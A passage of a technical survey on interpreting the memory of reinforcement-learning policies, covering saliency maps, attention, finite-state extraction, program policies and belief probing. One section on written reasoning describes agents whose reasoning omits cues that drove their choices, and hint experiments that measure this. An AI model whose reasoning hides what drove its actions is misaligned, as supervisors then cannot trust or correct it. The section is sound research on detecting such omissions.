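The same gap affects one of the most striking readings in the study by Greydanus and colleagues. Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time. As the ball approached, its own paddle was salient but the ball was not. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability and had learned a fixed series of actions against this one opponent. That may be right, but they blurred the ball in only one frame. The LSTM had already received many sharp frames, from which it could have stored the ball's position and speed. A policy that tracks the ball closely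 could therefore produce the same map. Blurring the ball for a whole rally, or changing its path partway through, would help to separate the two explanations. (One can also take gradients back through earlier steps, which measures how far back a policy's inputs matter.)

Greydanus and colleagues made a first attempt to measure the role of memory. They shrank the LSTM's cell values by 1% and recorded how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was greatest just before the ball hit the paddle. They acknowledged that the policy may simply be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. They also changed all the cells together, so the experiment doesn't show what the cells contain.

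### Turning a heatmap into a claim that can fail

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 46 claims about agents that researchers had based on saliency maps in 11 papers. In every case, the researchers took a salient area to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three claims came with a further experiment. Greydanus and colleagues made eight of the claims, including the one about Pong, and ran no further experiment for any of them. Some claims were almost impossible to falsify, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

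Atrey and colleagues proposed a fixed form for these claims: a concept is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. One can then change the concept in the game itself and see whether the results fit. They did this with Toybox, a set of Atari games whose internal state a researcher can edit, so that every altered screen is one the game could draw. (Blurring or masking pixels can create screens that the game could never produce.)

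Their first case was Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Good agents often open a tunnel at one side of the wall and send the ball through it, and saliency maps highlight the tunnel. If the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, the tunnel should stay salient when it moves. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and found that salience on the tunnel weakened when the shift was in one direction and grew when it was in the other. The salience was still uneven when they also moved the ball and paddle. This counts against the claim that the agent recognises tunnels in general, though it may still have learned to use a tunnel in one place.

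In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which could mean that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down, with 50 runs for each change. All four changes affected the rewards to different degrees, usually because the agent died early, but the salience of the score hardly changed. On maps made by masking whole objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in salience ranged from 0.04 to 0.27.

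Under the definition used here, this policy uses the displayed score, since changing the score changed what the agent did. The map correctly highlighted the score, but it looked much the same whether the agent was playing well or badly, so it could not show how the policy used the score.

The third claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to avoid them. Recorded play weakly supported this under the blurring method, with correlations between distance and salience of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlations fell to between −0.13 and 0.13, with no consistent direction.

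The Breakout and enemy experiments measured changes in salience, not in the agents' actions. They show that the maps do not reliably match the concepts people read into them, but a policy might still avoid nearby enemies without the maps showing it. The agents also had no recurrent memory. Atrey and colleagues expected parts of their method to carry over to recurrent agents, but warned that repeated changes would work badly because such agents can remember them.

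Claims of the kind they criticised have continued to appear. In *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Pandev (2025) trained five agents for a million steps each on ten levels of CoinRun, a platform game, and compared their heatmaps. Some were made with Grad-CAM, which computes a coarse map from the gradients in a convolutional layer. Grad-CAM coverage was 37.6% for a curious agent, which earned extra reward for outcomes it had failed to predict, and 28.1% for a standard agent without this reward. Pandev inferred that the curious agent focused on platform edges and collectible objects, but did not test whether moving either changed the agent's actions. One of the five agents contained a transformer, but it compared positions within a frame rather than past steps, so its maps provide little evidence about memory.

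### Building attention into the agent

Researchers apply saliency methods to a finished network, but they can also build a network so that information has to pass through an attention mechanism whose weights they can inspect. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) did this for Atari in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*. A convolutional network with its own recurrent layer turns each frame into a grid of 27 × 20 positions, each with a key and a value. An LSTM produces four queries from its state at the previous step. For each query, it receives a weighted sum of the values, and these four sums are its only information about the new frame. The agent still performed well with this bottleneck, with a median score over the Atari games of 407% of human level, against 285% for a comparison agent without attention or an LSTM.

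Mott and colleagues tested their agent's attention maps with interventions. In one test, they pasted an extra fish into the underwater game Seaquest at a time and place where none had appeared in training. The agent gave the fish a high attention weight, moved towards it and fired. The shot did nothing because the fish existed only in the pixels, and the agent turned back and fired again. In another test, they set every attention weight below a tenth of the largest one to zero and rescaled the rest. Scores in four games did not fall, which suggests that the agent did not need the positions with small weights.

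This does not mean that the agent relied on what was visible at the bright spots. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that the input to an attention mechanism is not necessarily the input to the model. Here the recurrent layer below the attention combines each position with its neighbours at every step. After ten steps, a position can contain information from ten positions away and from frames that are no longer on the screen. Cutting the small weights does not reveal this mixing, because it happens before the weights apply.

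*Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) used a much stricter bottleneck. The agent divides a 96 × 96 image into 529 overlapping patches. Each patch splits one vote among all the patches, and the agent keeps the ten with the most votes. The controller, an LSTM with 16 units, receives only the coordinates of those ten patches, which are 20 numbers. Because gradients cannot pass through this selection, Tang and colleagues trained the agent with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many variations of the weights and favours those that score well.

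With a hard bottleneck like this, changing the 519 losing patches cannot change the controller's action if the same ten patches still win in the same order, because the controller receives identical input. A soft weight gives no such guarantee, because any weight above zero lets some information through, and a large value can make up for a small weight. But the losing patches also affect the ranking, so changing one may change the winners. The controller also may not use all ten positions it receives, and its memory contains positions from earlier frames that do not appear on the current map.

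Tang and colleagues changed the appearance of a car-racing game and tested agents on it without further training. The table gives average scores over 100 episodes. A score above 900 counts as solving the game.

| Agent | Original | Colours changed | Black bars at the sides | Red blob added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-patch bottleneck | 914 | 866 | 900 | 898 |
| World model | 901 | 655 | 166 | 446 |
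| World model trained by a genetic algorithm | 859 | 442 | 675 | 833 |
| PPO, a standard RL method | 865 | 505 | 615 | 855 |

These changes to the input are better evidence that the agent ignored the background than the attention maps are. They do not show that the bottleneck alone was responsible, because the agents also differed in how they learned and in size. The bottleneck agent had 3,667 trainable parameters, while the others had between about 446,000 and 4.7 million.

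### A large weight on something irrelevant

A transformer policy's attention weights can cover past observations as well as regions of a frame, so they seem well suited to explaining memory. Esslinger and colleagues trained their transformer on a grid task in which the agent first sees a coloured beacon and later has to go to the flag of the same colour. In one episode, the attention weight on the observation containing the green beacon was high at every later position, including the one where the agent saw the green flag. Esslinger and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had learned which observations matter, but noted that researchers were still studying whether attention weights can serve as explanations.

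An example with two tokens, the vectors that stand for two past observations, shows why the weights alone are not enough. Suppose that a policy in the T-maze attends to a lamp and a sign. The lamp has weight 0.9 and value $(0,1)$. The sign has weight 0.1 and value $(2s,0)$, where $s$ is +1 for left and −1 for right. The output of attention is

$$0.9\,(0,1)+0.1\,(2s,0)=(0.2s,\;0.9)$$

Suppose the policy turns left when the first entry of the attention output is positive and right when it is negative. The lamp receives 90% of the attention, but its value adds nothing to the first entry, so the sign determines every turn with the other 10%. Swapping the two weights gives $(1.8s,\,0.1)$, which reverses the attention map but leaves the turn unchanged.

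With one layer of attention and a linear readout $w$, each token contributes $\alpha_i\,(w\cdot v_i)$ to the score, which here is 0 for the lamp and $0.2s$ for the sign. These contributions don't show that the lamp takes weight that would otherwise go to the sign. If the policy chose its action at random, with the score as the log-odds of turning left, a left sign would lead to a left turn with probability 0.55. Without the lamp, the score would be 2 and the probability 0.88.

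### The dispute over attention as explanation

The argument over whether attention weights explain a network's output began in research on language. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks that process a text in both directions with a recurrent encoder, then use attention to average the encoder's hidden states. They reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

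*Attention is not Explanation* reports only weak agreement between attention weights and gradient saliency, measured with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.37 on film reviews. It rose to about 0.65 when the recurrent encoder was replaced with one that processes each word separately, and the same pattern appeared on every dataset. Changing the attention weights also did not always change the prediction. For one negative review, the trained network's attention fell on "waste", but a different set of weights that fell on "was" gave the same prediction.

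Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with gradients but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights from the text. Jain and Wallace had instead changed the weights separately for each text, by shuffling them at random or searching automatically for very different ones, and had not shown that any trained network would produce the altered weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that a second possible explanation does not make the first false, particularly when a network combines well over a hundred weights into one yes-or-no answer.

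In one of their own tests, they trained the network with its attention fixed at equal weights. On two sets of news texts, accuracy (measured by the F1 score) fell by less than 0.01, so the network hardly needed attention and the attention weights could not explain much. In another test, they gave the attention weights from the trained network to a simpler one that processes each word separately. When the task was to recognise diabetes from patient records, the simpler network scored 0.753 with those weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights. It scored 0.503 with weights from a network trained to make similar predictions using different attention. The trained weights therefore contained information about which words mattered, and another model could use it, but the test does not show that they reveal how the original network reached its answer.

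Some of the disagreement is about what an explanation is for. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that to find out which inputs a prediction depends on, people should use saliency methods, which are designed for that purpose. The Atari experiments show that saliency methods need checking too. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested with human participants whether attention maps help people trust and rely on a model appropriately. They chose tasks on which attention agreed well with other importance measures, but still concluded that it could not serve as an explanation.

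Jain and Wallace's most relevant result for policies with memory is that attention agreed better with gradients when each position contained one word than when a recurrent network had already mixed the words. Mott and colleagues' agent and the later layers of a transformer also apply attention to positions that already combine several inputs, so a first-layer attention map over separate observations is easier to defend.

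The equal-weights test also carries over, and the T-maze shows why it is needed. Suppose a transformer gives equal weight to 50 steps, and the sign has the value $s$ and every other step 0. The output is $0.02s$, and a policy that turns according to whether this number is positive or negative is always right, so a perfect return doesn't require a visible peak on the sign. Mott and colleagues ran a related check by retraining their agent on seven games with queries that did not depend on its memory. The median score fell from 541% to 275% of human level, so the memory-driven queries were useful. In Seaquest, however, the agents without them did much better.

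Wiegreffe and Pinter object to separating attention weights from the network that computes them. Their objection applies to policies too, because overwriting the weights may put the network in a state it would never reach by itself. Changing a past observation and letting the network compute new weights avoids this problem. In the task with the coloured flags, this means replacing the green beacon with one of another colour, keeping the later observations the same, and checking whether the agent now chooses the other flag.

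## Can a policy's memory be put into a form people can read?

Heatmaps leave the hidden state as a vector of unlabelled numbers. Another approach is to replace that vector with something a person can read, such as a diagram with a few states, a list of named quantities or a short program. Researchers can translate a trained network into such a form or build a policy that has it from the start. A translation is an approximation, so it may leave out what the original network does in rare situations. A policy built to be readable avoids this problem because it is the policy that runs, but it may get less reward, and it doesn't explain how any other network works.

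### Turning a recurrent network into a finite machine

A Moore machine is a finite-state machine with an action attached to each state. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of observation symbols, and two rules:

$$\hat h_t=\hat\delta(\hat h_{t-1},\hat o_t),\qquad a_t=\hat\pi(\hat h_t)$$

The first rule gives the next state from the last state and the new symbol. The second gives the action for that state. A machine for the T-maze needs five states: a start, two corridor states (one for each sign) and two for the turns. In the corridor state for "left", a corridor symbol leads back to the same state and the junction symbol leads to "turn left". A reader can see from the diagram that the policy remembers only the sign.

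Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extract such machines from trained recurrent policies. They first run the policy and record two things at each step: the hidden state, and the features that the network's early layers compute from the observation. For each of the two they then train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and reconstructs the input from it. Every entry of the code is rounded to −1, 0 or 1:

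$$b(x)=D(\text{quantize}(E(x)))$$

where $E$ is the encoder and $D$ the decoder. Rounding makes training awkward, because a small change in a weight usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, and the gradient is then zero. Koul and colleagues get round this by computing the gradient as if the rounding step were absent. They also replace the usual tanh, which is steep at zero and so makes the value 0 hard to produce, with

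$$\phi(x)=1.5\tanh(x)+0.5\tanh(-3x)$$

which is flat there.

Next, Koul and colleagues insert the autoencoders into the policy. One goes between the observation features and the recurrent layer, the other on the path that carries the hidden state to the next step. All of the network's memory now has to pass through a code with finitely many values. The reconstructions are imperfect, so the altered network may play worse. If it does, they fine-tune it on recorded play to match the original's action probabilities.

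Extracting the machine involves running the altered network, numbering each distinct code, and recording which state and symbol led to which next state. The last step, minimisation, merges states that never lead to different actions. Suppose a T-maze network has a slightly different code in each of 50 corridor cells after a left sign. All 50 codes produce the same action, and the same later observations would lead to the same later actions, so they become one state. Minimisation also merges symbols with identical effects.

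### Checking the method on tasks with a known answer

A small machine is convincing only if the method that produced it also finds the correct machine in cases where that machine is known. Koul and colleagues built three tasks to test this. In each, the environment is always in one of four modes, and the agent earns a reward at the end of the episode if its action matched the mode at every step. The agent sees only a number between 0 and 1, never the mode.

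In Amnesia, the mode can change at every step and the number always reveals it, so the best policy needs no memory. In Blind, the number is pure noise but the modes follow a fixed sequence, so the agent has to count steps. In Tracker, a mode can last several steps and the number reveals it only on the first, so the agent has to store the mode, count how long it has lasted, and read the number again when the next mode starts.

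The policies were GRUs with eight hidden units, trained to copy the best policy. For Amnesia, the method found a machine with four states and four symbols, in which each symbol always leads to the same state, whatever the previous state. For Blind, it found ten states and a single symbol, so observations cannot affect the machine's behavior. For Tracker, it found ten states and four symbols. The method found these machines, which are the correct minimal ones, in 11 of 12 combinations of task and code size. The exception was Tracker with the two shortest codes, which gave a machine with 50 states and 98% accuracy.

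Koul and colleagues also tried seven standard sets of binary strings, where the policy must accept or reject each string. One set requires an even number of zeros and an even number of ones, much like the parity task, where no ranking of frames by importance works. With a 16-entry code, the network visited 316 distinct codes, which minimisation reduced to the correct four states. With an eight-entry code, accuracy fell to 96% and 115 states remained after minimisation. The result therefore depends on the length of the code, and an analyst who does not know the right answer can detect a poor choice of length only from the drop in accuracy.

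### Atari policies with very few states

Nobody knew the right machine in advance for six Atari games. The policies were GRUs with 32 hidden units. Koul and colleagues tried four combinations of code sizes per game, so the results below are given as ranges.

| Game | Score of original | Score of machine | States | Observation symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
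| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

The smallest Pong machine plays perfectly with three states, one per action, and ten symbols. Each symbol always leads to the same state, whatever the current state, so the machine needs no memory, as in Amnesia. The Bowling and Freeway machines have only one symbol, as in Blind. The Freeway machine goes up at every step. The Bowling machine plays an opening sequence and then repeats a loop, a pattern that Koul and colleagues say is not obvious from watching the game.

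In four of the games, translation lowered the score little or not at all. In Breakout, even the best machine scored 45% less than the original. After clearing the first board, a player has to press the fire button to continue, and the machine never did because the autoencoders reconstructed that rare situation badly. The Breakout diagram would therefore mislead a reader about what the original network does there. Equal scores in the other games are also weaker evidence of a faithful translation than they seem, because two policies can earn the same return by different means.

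A small diagram still has to be interpreted. The ten Pong symbols are unlabeled classes of frames, and Koul and colleagues did not work out what the symbols or the states mean.

### What minimisation hid

Three years later, *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2021), by a group that included two of the same researchers, gave a deeper reason why the small machines were hard to interpret. Minimisation preserves the actions, but it can merge situations that have nothing in common to a person. The paper shows four Pong frames from quite different moments of play that all lead into one state of the minimal machine.

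They therefore start from the large machine and simplify only its drawing, which leaves the policy's behaviour unchanged. A run of states with no branches becomes a single arrow labelled with its length. Parallel arrows between two states become one, and a loop that the policy always repeats a fixed number of times becomes part of the run. The drawing still shows the decision points, which are the states where the next state depends on the observation.

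To find out what the policy responds to at a decision point, Danesh and colleagues take two observations $o_1$ and $o_2$ that lead to different branches. They use integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradient along a straight path from one input to the other:

$$S_i=(o_{1,i}-o_{2,i})\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(o_2+\alpha(o_1-o_2)\big)\,d\alpha,\qquad \sum_iS_i=f(o_1)-f(o_2)$$

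Here $f$ is an entry of the observation code just before rounding, and $S_i$ is pixel $i$'s share of the difference. This avoids the plain gradient's failure on the sign with score $\tanh(5x)$, because the integral from −1 to 1 gives the sign its full effect of almost 2. However, the frames along the path are blends that the game would never draw, so part of the objection to blurred screens also applies here.

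In Pong, the simplified drawing had one decision point. The policy reached it once per round and then entered one of three loops. Two frames that led to different loops looked almost identical. The map highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, and the ball starts in a very slightly different place in odd and even rounds. Someone looking at an ordinary saliency map might have concluded that the agent was tracking the ball.

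The last step tests whether such a choice affects the score. Danesh and colleagues remove one branch at a time, starting with the least used, and send the policy down the most common branch instead. If this doesn't hurt the score, they make the removal permanent. In Pong, this left only one loop, with no loss in score. The other results below are for one of the two code sizes they tried in each task.

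| Task | Decision points before → after | States after | Score before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 4 → 0 | 2,365 | 404 → 404 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 43 → 0 | 612 | 3,060 → 3,060 |
| Space Invaders | 102 → 0 | 1,314 | 1,820 → 1,820 |
| Cart-pole balancing | 6 → 2 | 4 | 500 → 500 |
| Acrobot (a swinging two-link arm) | 9 → 2 | 4 | −77.1 → −80.7 |
| Lunar Lander | 195 → 184 | 1,387 | 180.4 → 172.2 |

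Pruning removed every decision point from the policies for all seven Atari games. Each pruned policy plays a fixed series of actions regardless of what is on the screen. Danesh and colleagues compare the original policies to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes to a shop by whether the temperature is an odd or even number.

A policy can use information without needing it. The driver uses the temperature to choose a route but does not need it to reach the shop. The Pong policy likewise used the ball's starting position without needing it. Swapping the observation detects whether a policy uses the information, while pruning detects whether the return depends on it.

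The two studies also give opposite accounts of Pong. The minimal machine chooses actions from the current frame without using memory, while the pruned machine chooses them without using the frame. Both can be accurate descriptions of perfect play because these versions of the games are deterministic. If every episode runs through the same frames in the same order, a rule from frames to actions and a rule from step numbers to actions produce the same game, and observing more episodes cannot show which rule the policy uses. Minimisation favours the first rule because it requires fewer states. One Pong machine had 380 states and 374 symbols before minimisation, or about 142,000 combinations, and a repetitive game probably visits very few of them. The minimiser can fill in the rest in whatever way makes the machine smallest.

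Determinism also limits the main finding because, as Danesh and colleagues acknowledge, a fixed series of actions can always match the best return in a deterministic game. They argue that the networks could have learned a more general use of the screen but apparently did not. In the control tasks, where the start or the dynamics vary, the observations did matter. The pruned cart-pole machine uses a simple rule, switching from pushing left to pushing right once the pole's velocity passes a threshold. But the Lunar Lander machine kept well over a thousand states, and randomised Atari games gave large machines in which different episodes shared few states. Danesh and colleagues could not tell whether the method fails in these cases or the policies consist of many memorised sequences.

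### Learning a discrete memory from the start

Translation would be unnecessary if the policy had a few discrete memory states to begin with. Koul and colleagues could not train quantised networks from scratch on Atari, but it is possible on small problems. Nishimori, Koyamada and Ishii (2023), in *End-to-End Policy Gradient Method for POMDPs and Explainable Agents*, give the policy an internal state $y_t$ that can take only a fixed number of values, and let the network choose it at random in the same way as it chooses the action:

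$$\pi(a_t,y_t\mid o_t,o_{t-1},y_{t-1})=\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t,y_t)\;\xi_\phi(y_t\mid o_{t-1},y_{t-1})$$

Training treats the pair $(a_t,y_t)$ as a single action and makes pairs that led to high returns more likely, so an ordinary RL algorithm can train the memory along with the rest of the policy. After training, Nishimori and colleagues run the policy 10,000 times and draw a graph of the results. Each node is a combination of observation and internal state that occurred in those runs, labelled with its most likely action.

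One of their two tasks is similar to the T-maze. One end is "heaven" (a reward of 1) and the other is "hell" (−1), and the agent can see whether heaven is on the left or the right only from its starting tile. With two internal states available, the policy used one for each side and walked to the correct end. The graph also showed that the agent wasted a step at the start when heaven was on the right.

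In the other task, a tiger waits behind one of two doors. The reward is −1 for opening its door, 0.1 for opening the other, and −0.01 for listening, which gives the wrong side 15% of the time. According to the graph, the agent opens the opposite door after hearing the tiger on the same side at least twice in a row. One report is too few because, by Bayes' rule, it puts the tiger on that side with probability 0.85, and the average reward for opening the opposite door is then 0.85 × 0.1 − 0.15 × 1 = −0.065. After two matching reports, the probability is about 0.97 and the average reward is +0.067.

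This graph describes the policy itself over the situations it meets, except that it uses only the most likely action. Nishimori and colleagues did not compare the policy with a recurrent network, so it is unknown how much return it loses. They compared it with a policy that had no memory, which did no better than chance, and with an older method of training discrete states. The designer has to fix the number of states beforehand (two here, ten for the tiger problem), and they expect the method to suit only fairly simple tasks.

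### Making the policy predict named variables

An analyst still has to work out what a discrete state stands for. Lanier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Policies in Hindsight-Observable POMDPs through Partially Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by deciding the meaning in advance. They rely on the fact that a simulator knows the true state during training, even if the agent will see only camera images later. One network, $g$, predicts the named state variables from a short sequence of images, for example the position and speed of a cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole on it. A second network chooses the action from those predictions:

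$$\pi(o)=\tilde\pi\big(g(o),h(o)\big),\qquad \mathcal L=\mathcal L_{RL}+\beta\,\mathcal L_S$$

The loss combines the usual RL objective with the prediction error, and $\beta$ sets the balance. The optional part $h$ adds $K$ unnamed variables for anything the named ones leave out. If $K$ is 0, the action depends on the images only through the named variables.

Making the memory readable did little harm to performance in these experiments. With $K=0$, the policies learned faster than ordinary end-to-end policies in five of six settings, and in Acrobot they learned about as fast as a policy that saw the true state. The exception was Mountain Car, where the end-to-end policy did as well as one with the true state and the $K=0$ policy did worse. Adding two unnamed variables made up some of the difference. However, the end-to-end policies never received the true state during training. The advantage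 was smaller over methods that received it only for estimating returns, and it disappeared in Reacher, a robot-arm task. Policies trained on the true state and then connected to a predictor nearly always did badly, because they had never learned to cope with prediction errors.

Lanier and colleagues measure interpretability by how close the predictions are to the true variables. In Acrobot, the mean squared error was 0.78, compared with 16,260 for a layer of the same size in the end-to-end policy, which they call "entirely uninterpretable". This comparison is unfair to the end-to-end policy because the order and scale of its units are arbitrary, so it could encode the state perfectly and still have an enormous error. The large error shows that the units have no labels, but only a probe could show whether the information is missing.

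A named variable could still carry information that its label doesn't describe, because the RL objective also adjusts $g$. If the predicted position of the cart were 0.01 too high after one signal and 0.01 too low after another, the squared error would rise by only 0.0001, but the second network could learn to act on the difference. One test is to replace the predictions with the true values and check whether the actions change.

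A single number also summarizes an agent's uncertainty poorly. In Kaelbling and colleagues' corridor, the belief after one move was (0.1, 0.45, 0, 0.45). The prediction that minimizes expected squared error is the average position, 2.8. A reader would take that to mean that the agent thinks it is near cell 3, the one cell it has ruled out. Because $g$ receives only a short sequence of images, it can recover a speed but not a sign seen 50 steps ago.

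### Programs with memory variables

A program can store any information in a named variable and keep it for any length of time. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent write policies as programs. The agent, OpenAI's Codex running on the GPT-6 Astra model, was given an environment's source code. It wrote a program that chooses actions, tested it, and revised it, using at most 1,600 episodes per task. The finished program runs without the language model and receives the same observations as the RL policies it is compared with.

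One of the programs controls units in the strategy game StarCraft II, where Stalkers shoot from a distance and Zealots fight at close range. A Stalker retreats if an enemy Zealot is within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 if fewer than four steps have passed since the Stalker last fired. This rule requires a step counter and one remembered number, the time of the last shot. A reader can see where the program stores that number and which decision depends on it. A variable that no rule refers to cannot affect the action, so the text shows which information is used as well as which is encoded. Establishing both for a network takes a probe and an intervention.

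The programs did better than standard RL methods that lack a world model in 15 of 16 tasks. One of the 15 was a memory task much like the T-maze, where the programs succeeded every time and DQN, a basic RL method, averaged 22%. The programs did worse on tasks that need precise control. Given only recorded data, they averaged 59.9 on nine simulated walking and running tasks, compared with 80.6 for the best RL method. On six robot-hand tasks, also with only recorded data, they averaged 17.4, compared with 34.8 for copying the recorded actions.

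Access to the source code mattered less than the title suggests. Without it, the agent's programs did worse in eight of the 16 tasks, better in three and equally well in five. Access did change what the programs could infer about things out of sight. In a maze of four rooms, both versions always reached the goal, but the one based on the source code included the rule that each inner wall has exactly one opening. It could therefore fill in walls it had not seen, and it needed 28.4 steps on average instead of 34.4.

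Zhang and colleagues also varied how much the programs could see. In BabyAI, a set of grid tasks with written instructions, they had a new program written for each size of view. On a task with a sequence of targets, success was 100% with views of both 7 × 7 and 3 × 3 cells, but the average episode grew from 60 steps with the larger view to 136 with the smaller one. The programs made up for the smaller view by using memory (one builds a map as it goes) and by walking more. The success rate alone would not have shown the extra walking.

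A separate experiment tested finished programs with views they were not written for. In four grid tasks, programs that always succeeded with a 7 × 7 view succeeded in at most 11% of episodes with any other view, even one that showed the whole grid. They failed because they incorrectly parsed observations of a different size, not because they lacked information. One revision, made without any new trials, restored success to between 99% and 100%.

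The StarCraft observations keep their format when the sight radius changes, so these results look easier to interpret. The table gives the percentage of battles won. QMIX is an RL method for teams.

| Battle | Program, radius 9 | Same program, radius 5 | Revised program, radius 5 | QMIX, radius 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 100 | 93.3 | 96.3 | 83.7 |
| 8 Marines against 9 | 85.3 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 95.3 |
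| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 and 6 | 100 | 5.7 | 34.0 | 31.0 |

QMIX won 95% of the Marine battles with the narrow view, so that view contains enough information to win. The program failed because its rules depended on information beyond that view. In the last battle, QMIX's average win rate and its spread across three runs (a standard deviation of 53.69) are consistent with one run winning 93% of the time and two never winning, so a narrow view can be enough there too.

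The published part of the program for that last battle suggests another cause for the collapse. The program multiplies each observed distance by 9, the normal sight radius, which makes sense if the game reports distances as a fraction of that radius. If the game also does this at radius 5, it reports an enemy 2.5 units away as 0.5, which the program converts to 4.5 units, so it does not retreat in time. In that case, some of the collapse may be a scaling error. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to rules that rely on nearby units, and their results do not separate the two causes. The same error would be much harder to notice in a neural policy.

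The program is the policy itself, not an approximation of it, but not every program is easy to read. For a simulated running robot, the agent fitted a statistical regression to 10,000 recorded steps, and the coefficients are no more readable than a network's weights. Even in the StarCraft program, a reader can see that the threshold is 2.8 but not why. A program written for a task is also no evidence about what a neural network trained on the same task has learned.

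### Written reasoning as memory

Agents built on language models can keep their memory in ordinary sentences. In the T-maze, such an agent might write "the sign pointed left, so I should turn left at the junction" and read it later. This may be the most readable form of memory, but the note is only part of what the policy computes with. A transformer writes the note and turns it into an action, and if the original observation is still in its context window, it can act on that directly without using the note.

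To test whether the agent uses the note, one can change "left" to "right" in it and see whether the agent's turn changes. If the turn follows the altered note only when the original sign is no longer in the window, the agent normally relies on its observation of the sign and uses the note as a backup.

A note can also be incomplete. The agent might follow the colour of the junction walls, for example, while its reasoning mentions only the sign. A hint experiment looks for omissions of this kind. The experimenter asks a question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer, picks out the cases in which the hint changed the answer, and counts how often the written reasoning mentions it:

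$$F=\Pr(\text{reasoning mentions the hint}\mid\text{the hint changed the answer})$$

Answers also vary from run to run, so some apparent changes are due to chance. If 20 of 100 answers switch to the hinted option, but 5 would have switched anyway, the hint caused only about 15 of the switches, and there is no reason to expect the other 5 answers to mention it. Even if all 15 mentioned the hint, the apparent $F$ would be about 0.75.

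A low $F$ after this correction means that a supervisor who reads the reasoning will miss causes of the agent's choices. A high $F$ is less informative because it covers only the hints that the experimenter inserted. Mentioning a hint also does not prove that the rest of the reasoning is accurate, since the agent may name the hint and still misstate how it affected the answer.

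## Does the hidden state hold an estimate of what the agent cannot see?

A trained recurrent policy has no named variables, but theory suggests that its memory might contain a belief, which is a probability distribution over the environment's possible states given the agent's past observations and actions. The belief is all an agent needs from the past to act well, so a network trained to earn reward may learn to encode it, or at least the part that affects reward. In tasks small enough for researchers to calculate the correct belief, they can check whether they can decode it from the network's activations.

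### Why a network need not encode the whole belief

As Bakker's remark about irrelevant features suggests, a network may need only part of the belief to earn the full reward.

Suppose the sign in a T-maze is blurred, so that when the agent reaches the junction, the probability that the goal is on the left is either 0.55 or 0.99, given what it has seen. It should turn left in both cases, so a policy that outputs only the turn needs to store one bit. A network that estimates the expected reward of each turn must store more, because the correct estimates are 0.55 and 0.45 in one case and 0.99 and 0.01 in the other. If the agent will see the sign again before it turns, both networks must store the strength of the evidence so far to combine it properly with the new glimpse.

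If the environment also has a lamp that may be on or off and has no effect on reward, the full belief covers four combinations of goal and lamp and takes three numbers to specify, but the agent needs only the probability that the goal is on the left. The hypothesis to test is therefore that training makes the memory encode the parts of the belief that affect the network's current or later outputs and gradually lose the rest.

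### Mutual information between memory and belief

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) tested this on networks that learn action values. An action value is the expected discounted return from taking an action after a given history and acting optimally from then on. They compared five recurrent cells: the LSTM, the GRU, a simpler gated cell called the MGU, and two "bistable" cells, the BRC and nBRC.

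The agents learned T-mazes with corridors of length 50 and 100, and a version in which 30% of moves went in a random direction. They also learned Mountain Hike, where an agent must reach a summit using noisy altitude readings, and a harder version in which it does not know which way it is facing. Lambrechts and colleagues used Bayes' rule to calculate the exact belief in the mazes. On the mountain, where positions are continuous, they approximated it with a large sample of possible states.

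They then estimated the mutual information between the hidden state $h$ and the belief $b$:

$$I(h;b)=\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{p(h,b)}{p(h)\,p(b)}\right]$$

This is zero if the two are independent, and it grows as the hidden state reveals more about the belief. The probabilities in the formula are unknown, so Lambrechts and colleagues trained another network, $F$, to give high scores to hidden states and beliefs from the same moment and low scores to randomly matched pairs. Its scores give a lower bound:

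$$I(h;b)\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{\text{same moment}}[F(h,b)]-\log\mathbb E_{\text{random pairs}}\big[e^{F(h,b)}\big]$$

Training $F$ raises the bound towards the true value. As the agents trained, mutual information and return rose together. Cells with low returns, such as the LSTM in the mazes, also had low mutual information. The table shows how closely the two were related across all the cells.

| Task | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
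|---|---|---|
| T-maze, length 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-maze, length 100 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| T-maze, length 50, random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 |
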